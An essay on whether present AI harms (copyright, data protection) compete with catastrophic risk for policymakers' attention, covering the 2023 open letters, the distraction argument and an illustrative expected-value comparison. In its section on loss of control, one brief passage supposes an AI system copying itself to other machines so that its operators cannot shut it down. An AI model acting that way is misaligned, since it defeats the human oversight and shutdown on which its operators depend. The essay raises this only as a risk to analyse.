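# Present harms and catastrophic risk in AI policy: copyright, data protection and the competition for regulatory attention

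## Two kinds of concern and what it means for them to compete

Governments regulating artificial intelligence in the 2020s have faced two sets of demands. Writers, artists, publishers and privacy campaigners want them to deal with what AI companies have already done, above all the copying of protected works and personal information to build commercial products. Other people, including many AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies, want protection against disasters that more capable systems might cause. Some in the first group regard the second group's concern as a distraction, and some in the second think their problem is far more serious than everyone else's. Whether the two concerns compete depends partly on what "compete" means and partly on facts that may differ between Brussels, Washington, Sacramento and London.

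### What training copies

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots and image generators is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random and the model produces nonsense. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), illustrates the training of a language model with a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model estimates each token from the ones before it, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token ("people" after "There are few") slightly more likely. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In 2022, Google researchers trained a language model on more than two billion documents, including four million books. Many image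 models train on captioned pictures to which the developer has added random noise. The model learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed, and can eventually produce a new picture from pure noise and a caption.

To train a model, a developer needs the text and pictures on its own machines. It downloads them, converts them, filters them, moves them to fast storage and feeds them to the model in batches, making copies at nearly every step. The finished model may also contain copies, though how many is disputed. It cannot hold copies of everything it was trained on. The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out to the Office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up about 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up about 80,000. But an image model given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" has produced a near-exact copy of a portrait in its training data.

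The same act of copying raises separate questions under copyright and data protection law. If an AI developer copies a newspaper's profile of a local doctor, it needs the newspaper's permission or a legal exception, because the newspaper owns the wording. It also needs a lawful reason to process the information about the doctor, even though she doesn't own the article. A licence from the newspaper would settle only the copyright question.

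Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work. The Copyright Office, which advises but leaves decisions to the courts, thinks that building a training set plainly falls within that right. An American developer without a licence will therefore plead fair use, a doctrine that excuses some copying without permission, and will have to prove it. A court weighs at least four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer took, and the effect on the market for it. There is no formula for combining them, and the Office expected results to vary. A model for research or analysis is unlikely to produce substitutes for the novels in its training data. In the Office's view, a company goes beyond the established limits of fair use if it copies vast numbers of works in order to sell competing ones, especially if it got them illegally.

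The European Union's 2019 copyright directive instead contains a text and data mining exception, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis unless the owner has opted out. A European owner therefore has to object before the copying happens, rather than suing afterwards as an American owner can. Research organisations may copy for scientific purposes even if the owner has opted out. Rights holders told the Copyright Office that they disliked opt-outs, partly for practical reasons. The usual tool is robots.txt, a file of instructions to the programs that crawl websites. It works only if the crawler follows it, and whoever runs the site controls it, which is often not the person who wrote the book or took the photograph.

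Data protection law focuses on the individual. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual, even if it is publicly available online. An organisation that processes such data needs a lawful basis. Consent is one, but a developer that scrapes the web can hardly ask everyone whose data it collects, so developers tend to rely on another, "legitimate interest". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national regulators keep their interpretation of the GDPR consistent, sets out the test for that basis in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real; building a conversational assistant could qualify. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose.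 Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the developer's interest. This depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect, including whether they knew that their data was online.

The GDPR also gives people a right of access (to learn what data an organisation holds about them and get a copy) and, in some circumstances, a right to have that data erased. Both rights are easier to apply to a customer database than to a model's weights. A developer can delete a record from a dataset, but the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, told the Copyright Office that it knew of no technology able to remove whole works at scale from a model after training. Removing a person's details poses much the same problem. Regulators have to judge case by case whether a finished model contains personal data at all. The EDPB refused to presume that it does not.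 For a model to count as free of personal data, the likelihood of getting someone's data out of it, deliberately or by accident, has to be insignificant.

### Catastrophe by misuse and by loss of control

Catastrophic risk, the second kind of concern, is the chance that AI causes mass death or damage on a comparable scale. Some laws, such as California's SB 53, define it with numerical thresholds. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. An engineered disease that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

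The engineered disease is also the standard example of misuse, in which someone with bad intentions and little laboratory training uses a model as a tutor and gets further than they could have alone. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. A company might give an AI system wide access to computers and a goal that is slightly wrong. Because being switched off would stop it reaching the goal, the system might copy itself to other machines until its operators could no longer shut it down. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the underlying difficulty, which researchers call the control problem, as that of specifying complex human objectives perfectly in code. According to the paper, the probability that people assign to such an outcome is arguably one of the roots of the disagreement. One camp expects that it will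 eventually be possible to build uncontrollable systems, while the other considers the probability negligible or zero for the foreseeable future.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Commentators often call the first kind of concern near-term and the second long-term. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed that these terms conflate several distinctions. One author they examined defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise when AI is much more advanced. Others used the terms for how speculative or extreme an issue is. Prunkl and Whittlestone distinguished four dimensions, each a spectrum: how advanced the AI has to be, how far off the impacts are, how certain they are, and how large they are.

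This confusion has harmed debate. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the risk now. The labels also carry a judgement. Bristow and colleagues note that "near-term" can make people sound short-sighted and "long-term" can make them sound wise, even though bias and inequality will be around for decades and the control problem could do serious harm within one decade.

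Copyright, data protection and AI-assisted bioweapons come out roughly like this on the four dimensions:

| | Copyright | Data protection | AI-assisted bioweapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the harm occurs** | Already, though lost income may follow for years | Already, though weaker norms of privacy may outlast today's models | Perhaps soon, perhaps never; the effects could be permanent |
| **How certain it is** | The copying is certain; its illegality and its cost to owners are in dispute | The processing is certain; what a given model retains is not | Uncertain, since it takes a rare attacker and successful laboratory work |
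| **How large it is** | Millions of works; mostly financial loss | Very many people; usually slight for each, sometimes grave | Up to mass death |
| **What capability it needs** | None: the copying comes before the model can do anything | None for the collection; a model must be able to reproduce data to leak it | Enough to guide a novice through expert work |

The last column does not look especially "long-term". In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give a novice this sort of help. Bioweapons may therefore be quite close to copyright in timing and capability. The two differ mainly in certainty and size, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that this tension between well-understood problems and potentially extreme ones divides the two communities. They also warned that the simple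 division hides the lasting effects of present systems. Data privacy was a common example of a near-term issue, but they asked how data-hungry applications might affect privacy norms in the long run.

### Why agendas are short

A government can know about a problem without acting on it. The political scientist John Kingdon defined the agenda as the subjects to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time, a definition still used in Maricopa's open textbook *Agendas and Agenda Setting*. Reaching the agenda does not guarantee action either. According to the textbook, Congress enacts 3 per cent of proposed bills.

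Kingdon's theory is that three things have to coincide: attention to a problem, a workable solution, and a political motive to adopt it. These develop separately. Attention shifts quickly from issue to issue, while a serious proposal can take years or decades to mature, so by the time politicians care about a problem it is too late to start designing a solution. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, concludes that the people who succeed have a solution ready when the brief window of opportunity opens. If that is right, policymakers may well act on a modest harm that has a finished bill before a much larger harm that has none.

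Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones attribute the shortage of attention to how institutions handle information. Specialist communities of officials, legislative committees and interest groups deal with thousands of issues at once, mostly out of public view, and change policy a little at a time. Large changes tend to happen when Congress and the president take up an issue, but they consider only one or a few prominent issues at a time. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, give the example of American crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three trends then diverged, and specialists went back to handling the issue.

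Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that attention to one problem almost always leaves less room on the agenda for others, so a warning that would have led to action in a quiet year may lead to none in a crowded one. They call this a crowding effect, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

Two issues within AI don't necessarily crowd each other out. A hearing on runaway AI might instead displace one on farm subsidies. When interest in a subject surges, new participants join the debate and the subject gets more room on the agenda, so a scare about extinction could conceivably draw attention to copyright too. Jones and Baumgartner also put great weight on the image of an issue. Americans saw nuclear power as progress in the 1950s, but in the 1960s they came to associate it with environmental danger and the spread of weapons, which some specialists had presumably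 had in mind all along. AI also has several images, and the people who care about it may fight less over whether a legislature discusses AI than over which image of AI shapes the discussion.

### Three things to compete for

Bristow and colleagues record that the two camps disagree about whether money and effort for the two concerns are zero-sum. The dispute is hard to settle while "competition" covers several things, at least three of which need separate tests.

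One kind is public concern. Present harms and catastrophic risk compete for it if people who hear more about extinction come to worry less about their data or artists' incomes, which a survey experiment could detect. But a change in public concern may not affect lawmakers. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, in which public attention to AI led congressional attention only when people were discussing the economic side of AI. Discussion of its ethics had no such effect. This might encourage copyright campaigners, who can talk about jobs and income, more than privacy campaigners.

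Legislators and regulators can also lack the time to address both problems, even when the public worries about both. Committees have limited days for hearings, and agencies have limited staff. Evidence of this competition would be a fall in hearings, bills or investigations on one subject as those on the other rise. If Baumgartner and Jones are right about how institutions work, the competition should be strongest in a full legislature, which takes up big issues one at a time, and weaker among specialist agencies, which can work on different issues at once.

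In bargaining, a negotiator gives up something on one issue to win something on the other, such as dropping a copyright clause to keep a safety clause, or the reverse. Both issues must already be under discussion, which makes bargaining nearly the opposite of crowding out. Research that Signé reviews suggests that so much can happen at this late stage because a place on the agenda often yields only a commitment to do something, and a different set of people then builds the coalition and negotiates the terms. Trades are hard to prove, however. A clause may disappear because it was badly drafted or unpopular, and another clause's survival that same week is weak evidence of a deal unless a participant or a document confirms it.

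### Harms that already have a law

Copyright and data protection claims depend less on policymakers' attention than most complaints about present harms do. Many of the problems that critics of AI raise, such as inequality, the mistreatment of workers, environmental damage and the concentration of power, have structural causes, and existing laws often fail to cover them. Bias is a partial exception because many countries ban discrimination, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model treated her group worse. People with copyright or data protection claims can point to something specific, such as a book they wrote or a false or private statement about them. They can also rely on statutes that were in force before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

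They can also go to institutions that don't wait for a parliament. Judges have to deal with lawsuits whether or not Congress acts, and dozens of copyright suits over AI were pending in the United States by May 2025. That month the Copyright Office concluded that the existing legal framework was adequate and that government intervention in the licensing market would be premature. In Europe, the Irish data protection authority sent the EDPB questions about AI models on 4 September 2024 and received an answer on 17 December, with no legislature involved. Baumgartner and colleagues observe that a campaign blocked in one venue may succeed in another, and these campaigns had more venues than most from the start.

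Existing law still leaves gaps in both copyright and data protection. Only the developer knows for certain what it copied, so a copyright owner may not know whether there is anything to sue over, and a general duty to disclose training data usually requires new legislation. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation and that the earlier breach should not affect that operation. Authors and privacy campaigners therefore compete for legislatures' time with people worried about catastrophe, who have fewer alternatives because they cannot sue over, for example, a pandemic that has not happened.

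## The 2023 open letters and the charge of distraction

In 2023 the disagreement over which of these problems should come first became a public quarrel in open letters, statements and editorials. Everyone involved wanted governments to act, but in different ways, and copyright and privacy came up less often than one might expect.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The quarrel began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works mostly on catastrophic risks. The letter was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories, who numbered 27,565 by early May, called on AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not. They also wanted permanent measures, including regulators dedicated to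 AI, tracking of the most capable systems, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

The letter mentions neither copyright nor privacy. Yet its signatories included Craig Peters, chief executive of the picture agency Getty Images, and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, which Getty was then suing for training an image generator on its photographs. A pause would not have done much for Getty because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it would not have applied to systems already on the market.

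The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought that fearmongering about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They accused the signatories of ignoring harms that were already happening, listing the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" first. They asked for regulation to make companies document and disclose their training data, and they wanted a say for artists whose work, as they saw it, companies had stolen. They didn't use the words "copyright" or "privacy" either, but "data theft" covers both grievances.

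The accusation was a little unfair, because the signatories had asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and take over people's jobs, and many people were already worrying about both. It was entirely fair on the question of how companies got their data. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of Stochastic Parrots, also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major supporter.

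In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded that people should recognise science fiction presented as science and concentrate on today's problems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories, who included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention copyright or privacy, and it proposed no policy. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center, said that societies could manage several risks at once and counted bias and misinformation among the urgent ones. But the executives' signatures gave critics a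 new reason for suspicion. Timnit Gebru asked why anyone should trust warnings from the people who had put billions into the companies.

The editors of *Nature* sided with the critics in a June editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They likened the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand (Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). They argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them, and they called for action on "actual risks" instead.

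The last round concerned the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two days before it opened, Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, announced that more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners had written to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International and several trade union federations. They called the summit a closed-door event, too concerned with remote risks and too friendly to the companies that build the systems. They wrote about workers fired by algorithm, borrowers unfairly profiled by lenders, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and artists and small businesses squeezed out by a few large companies. These complaints are close to the concerns of copyright and data protection, but the letter named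 neither. The signatories asked for an equal say for the people affected and for action on all these problems, but didn't propose a particular law.

They were right about the agenda. Erich Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, found that three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had explained in advance that they considered bias, misinformation and job losses important, but thought that existing international processes and national institutions could deal with them better. This is a reasonable division of labour, provided that those institutions do their part.

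### The argument, premise by premise

Most of these critics were writing short pieces for the general public and did not spell out how concern about extinction was supposed to lead to neglect of everything else. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to do it for them. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and so has a stake in the answer. Another of the seven authors is Carina Prunkl, who had earlier argued with Jess Whittlestone against the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They built the argument out of press articles, interviews and blog posts, and admit that it may not do justice to any individual critic. It goes like this:

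1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives come to dominate the discussion of AI policy, and argue for regulating themselves;
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislative proposals at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms that AI causes today.

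If both premises are true, then talk of existential risk does distract from present harms. For each alleged effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the pattern exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether the pattern would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues know of no evidence that fear of extinction contributed to the increase. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. Swoboda and colleagues add that more investment need not mean more neglect of present harms, since the extra money could pay for work on those as well as on future ones. This is less reassuring to a novelist, because most money invested in generative AI goes into building and running models, and building them involves copying. A critic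 could also cite a point that Gebru and colleagues made in 2023, that the language of such warnings makes software sound more capable than it is. That might well help to sell the software, but it would not by itself show that the warnings distract from present harms.

The claim about executives is harder to dismiss. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the Statement on AI Risk, and that executives dominate policy discussions in many industries simply because they are rich and well connected. Tobacco and energy companies gained influence while playing down the risks of their products, so it would be odd if AI companies gained it by exaggerating theirs.

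The best reply to this came in September 2025 in Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group. They argue that extinction is a convenient worry for an AI company. Its profits are safe if AI remains controllable, and they won't matter if AI kills everyone. Either way, the risk costs investors nothing in the near term, and the company can look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for more immediate harms. Tobacco companies had no such option because the product they were already selling was giving their customers cancer.

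This explains why a company might want to change the subject, but a motive isn't evidence that any company succeeded. The executives' motives also differed. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, both made the distraction argument themselves. It seems a company can benefit from emphasizing either kind of risk, depending on which regulation it is trying to avoid.

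Swoboda and colleagues offer two examples against the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future, and neither is very strong. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. This shows that companies care about embarrassing outputs, but it is weak evidence about their lobbying, since apologising for a bad picture commits a company to far less than conceding that it needed a licence for its training data. The other example is a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from raising safety risks with regulators. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI wanted less talk of every kind of harm. But a company could equally well want to discuss distant risks on its own terms while keeping its employees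 quiet about specific ones.

Their better argument is that the strategy would be reckless. A company that tells legislators its future products might kill everyone is likely to get more regulation, although this was still open to doubt in 2024.

### Legislators since 2024

The fourth alleged effect concerns legislators. Swoboda and colleagues relied on events of 2023 and 2024, so this part of their paper is now dated. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, the one that dealt with catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that politicians could in theory write rules that take effect only when AI reaches certain capabilities, but conclude that politicians were not doing so.

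The veto was weak evidence about attention, because California's legislature had already spent months on the bill and passed it before Newsom rejected it. A year later Newsom signed another frontier-safety bill, SB 53. New York enacted its own, the RAISE Act, and in 2026 members of Congress put forward several more. These measures target the developers of the most capable models, and years of warnings about catastrophe probably influenced them. The premise is therefore true now, whether or not it was in 2024, if it means that political leaders devote *some* of their proposals to what more advanced AI might do, but nobody has shown that they devote most of them to it.

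The new laws also weaken the critics' claim that AI companies talked about catastrophe to escape regulation, since the companies now face regulation of catastrophic risk. A critic can answer that the duties are light, and that a company might gladly accept them if they kept legislators away from its training data. The existence of a safety law can't settle whether it displaced other regulation, so one has to look at what else the same legislature did. California, for instance, enacted a law on disclosing training data in the same month as the 2024 veto.

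### Whether attention moved

Even if all four effects were real, the second premise would still need defending. Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention is always zero-sum. They suggest that existential risk is a broad subject, and that thinking about it may lead people to consider many other dangers. They concede that the two concerns can pull policy in different directions. Someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their datasets first, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

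They rely for evidence on Grunewald, who noticed at the end of 2023 that people kept asserting or denying the distraction claim without checking it. Grunewald acknowledged that he works closer to the existential-risk camp. He looked at policy, internet searches, social media followers and funding, and considered a comparison with environmentalism.

On policy, he cited the same executive order, along with bipartisan bills that members of Congress had introduced since June 2023 on privacy-enhancing technology, workers' rights, deepfakes and transparency. He counted the Bletchley summit as only weak evidence for the other side, because it makes sense for an international meeting to discuss dangers that are necessarily global. An environmental summit might likewise discuss climate change rather than litter, even if the delegates cared more about litter.

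Grunewald estimated how much Google searches about existential risk affected searches on other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. For most topics, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, seemed to increase. Searches for copyright fell the most, by about 0.3 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.1 to 0.44) when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation.

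This result deserves little weight. The method assumes that no other hidden influence affects both kinds of search, which Grunewald admitted is unlikely. "Copyright" is also a very broad search term, used for song lyrics and school essays as well as for AI. Copyright searches rose after the spring of 2023, by more than those for any other topic he tracked. At most, the model is evidence that they would have risen further if people had been less interested in extinction. Still, copyright was the clearest exception in the one well-known study cited against the distraction argument.

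Critics of AI gained followers faster during and after the burst of publicity about extinction, and their funding held up. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also renewed its support for the research institute that Gebru had founded, at a higher annual rate. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But none of the organisations whose grants Grunewald compared is chiefly a copyright or data protection group, and foundations can take a year or more to change their minds. His figures rule out a sudden collapse in support but not a slow decline. Researchers at the University of Zurich later used survey experiments to test the effect on public concern directly.

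### Thorstad's version

According to Swoboda and colleagues, the philosopher David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, argued in a 2024 post that companies use existential risk to look safety-conscious, that politicians use it to cover their failure to deal with current problems, and that people in the field have repeatedly advocated policies at the expense of addressing pressing present harms. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) says that efforts to reduce existential risk have important benefits as well as identifiable harms. He lists distraction first among the harms, followed by surveillance, delays to technology and inequality.

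In October 2025 Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety that the main problem was the capture of the term "AI safety". He said it ought to cover many dangers, including military uses and the mass theft of information by foreign governments. Advocates have pushed to focus the term, research and philanthropic money on existential risk, which makes it harder for people working on anything else to get funding or attention.

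This version doesn't require any company to scheme. If a government sets up a safety institute or summit and its officials understand "safety" to mean preventing catastrophe, they may leave out privacy without anyone deciding that it is unimportant. This argument is also close to Jones and Baumgartner's crowding effect. Swoboda and colleagues don't really answer it, because they test whether executives and politicians behave in certain ways, and Thorstad's mechanism would work even if they all behaved well.

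On money, Thorstad has a definite trade to point to. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar, have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more, by his account, from things like preventing cheaply avoidable deaths to AI safety. Jacob Haimes, the podcast's host, objected that the sums are tiny compared with what the industry spends. He put spending on AI safety in 2024 at about $180 million, against $150 billion of private investment in AI. Thorstad replied that these donors care about where the next dollar does most good, so they need a very strong reason to take it away from something that works. (He disclosed that effective altruists had paid for much of his own research, so he is arguing against his funders' priorities.)

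This may well be the best-documented diversion in the dispute, but the people who lost out are those who might have received malaria nets. Their loss matters no less, but a donor who gave up on AI safety would probably go back to funding malaria prevention, and authors and privacy campaigners would be no better off.

Müller and Spielkamp trace a similar influence inside government. A fellowship funded by the same philanthropic network placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of distraction, because the forums those senators organised included sessions on privacy and copyright as well as one on doomsday scenarios.

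### How much the charge proves

The charge of distraction can mean either that talk of catastrophe diverts some attention from present harms, or that present harms go unregulated as a result. The first, weaker claim is almost certainly true. Three of the four sessions on risk on the Bletchley agenda were about catastrophic risk, and even Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction may occur in practice.

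The strong claim requires much more evidence, because its defenders would have to show that a government would otherwise have regulated the harm, and that attention to catastrophe, rather than lobbying, cost or disagreement about what the law should say, prevented it from doing so. It fails as a general claim about copyright and data protection, because regulators and courts were already applying existing law. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in the same week that Gebru and colleagues published their reply to the pause letter. The strong claim is more plausible for measures that need a new statute, such as a general duty to disclose training data.

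### The same complaint in reverse

Some people who worry about catastrophe think that present harms distract from it, rather than the reverse. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* collects retorts for them to use, including that the charge itself distracts from possible extinction, and that laws already exist for current harms while few deal with extinction-level threats. The point about existing law is serious, but it applies better to unlawful copying than to secrecy about what a company copied. The post also concedes that people have limited attention for AI.

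Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk and signed the pause letter, makes the complaint more carefully. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In his view, *Nature*'s editors dismissed the warnings of leading scientists without the expertise to do so, which he calls little short of reckless. He thinks regulation has to deal with both present harms and possible disasters. Brauner and Chan (2023) took the same position in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* that August.

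The reverse charge has even less evidence behind it than the original. Proving it would require an example of a safety measure that failed because legislators were busy with present harms, and neither Price nor the forum post gives one. Newsom's veto is the closest case. He objected that a bill about the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous, but he also worried about the burden on California's companies, and it is hard to say which reason mattered more.

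By late 2025 some of the critics had softened their position. AlgorithmWatch says that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to calculations in which even a small chance of extinction outweighs any number of present wrongs.

Grunewald, from the other side, had come to a similar view of where the disagreement lies. He argued that people who believe AI might kill everyone will never accept that the subject is a distraction, and that if the risk turned out to be minuscule, it would deserve no attention at all. He would rather the two sides argued about how large the risks are. This seems right about the people, but it overlooks that legislators who agreed exactly on the size of both problems would still have to decide which bill to take up first.

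## How the two are weighed against each other

Legislators with time for only one bill might choose the one that would prevent more harm, or they might start with the wrongs that companies have certainly committed, regardless of the total harm. Both approaches are reasonable, but they will often lead to different choices between a bill on copyright and one on AI-assisted bioweapons.

### Why catastrophe might come first

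The simplest reason to prioritize catastrophic risk is scale. Training on a novel without permission costs its author some income, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill millions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, repeat a standard point from the study of existential risk, that a disaster need not be likely to be worth preventing. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a small probability of an enormous loss is still a large expected loss.

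Catastrophes are also hard to put right. A court can make a company pay authors years after it copied their books, but no payment helps the dead. Governments often learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, and an extinction would leave nobody to learn. (Some present harms are irreversible too. A leaked medical record stays leaked, and a developer may have no way of getting a book out of a trained model.)

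Institutions also take time to build, and *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) gives an example from arms control. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons failed in 1946. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists worked to persuade officials that defences against ballistic missiles were a bad idea, but the treaty limiting them came only in 1972. If controlling AI takes that long, governments have to start well before the danger is obvious. This is a good argument for starting early but a weaker one for putting catastrophe first, because a government can work on both problems at once, for example by hiring biologists while its parliament debates copyright.

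### Why present harms might come first

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks the risks of AI by how good the evidence is and how tractable the problem is, and concludes that governments should deal with observable harms before speculative ones. Its examples are job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power, but the reasoning applies at least as well to copyright and data protection, since establishing that companies copied books doesn't require a forecast. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps various speakers' arguments about AI risk, records a related argument that if the danger is centuries away, people living nearer to it will be better placed to act. That reasoning is valid, but the progress of the past few years makes it hard to defend the premise that the danger is so distant.

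Present harms also have identifiable victims. An author can name the book that was copied, testify about it and say whether a remedy worked, whereas nobody can identify the people who would have died without a biosecurity law. Authors are therefore easier to help, but it is less clear that they deserve help more, because the people a future pandemic would kill are just as real.

Some of those victims also have rights, and a common view is that a government may not trade these away for a small benefit to everyone else. The remedies are also familiar, since courts already award damages, publishers already sell licences, and a regulator can order a company to stop processing data. There is some comparable experience with preventing pandemics, but none with preventing an AI system from escaping human control.

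### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that AI causes a billion deaths, or 100,000 expected deaths a year. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the expected loss is about $1 trillion a year. Suppose also that unlicensed training costs copyright owners $1.5 billion a year (Anthropic agreed to a one-time payment of that amount to settle claims over pirated books), and that a copyright law would prevent all of it.

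The safety problem is more than 600 times as large. But the copyright law removes the whole of its problem, and the safety law may barely dent its own. If *p* is the yearly probability, *D* the number of deaths, *V* the value of a life, *r* the share of the risk that the safety law removes and *C* the loss that the copyright law prevents, the safety law does more good only if

*r* > *C* / (*p* × *D* × *V*)

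With these numbers, it has to cut the risk by more than 0.15 per cent of its size, from 1 in 10,000 to 0.9985 in 10,000. That sounds easy, but a law that made companies publish documents they were going to publish anyway would not manage it. The bar also moves a long way with the probability:

| Yearly chance of a billion deaths | Expected loss per year | Cut in risk needed to beat the copyright law | Value per year of a 1 per cent cut |
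|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | 0.015 per cent | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | 0.15 per cent | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 billion | 15 per cent | $100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 billion | Impossible | $10 million |

In the last row, even a law that eliminated the risk would be worth less than the copyright law. The ranking also depends on how much a law cuts the risk. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, a law that cuts the risk by 1 per cent is easily worth more than the copyright law, but one that cuts it by 0.1 per cent is worth $1 billion, which is less than the copyright law.

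Some of the assumptions favour the safety law. The $10 million is an American figure for the value of an American life, and few countries would use one so high. If Congress counted only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population, the expected loss would fall to roughly $40 billion and the safety law would have to cut the risk by nearly 4 per cent. Another assumption favours the copyright law. AI companies keep the licence fees they don't pay, so an economist might count much of the $1.5 billion as a transfer rather than a loss to society. The calculation also leaves out the cost of complying with either law.

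No law would secure the full $1 trillion, so comparing that figure directly with $1.5 billion is a mistake. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley instead value the reduction in risk that a particular programme might achieve. Their ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, and with a steep discount because the benefit comes later, the programme is worth $646 billion. At most about $10 billion would go on AI, so this is better evidence for catastrophe policy in general than for an AI safety law. The 0.1-point reduction is also a judgement, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly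 by saying that it is a modest target.

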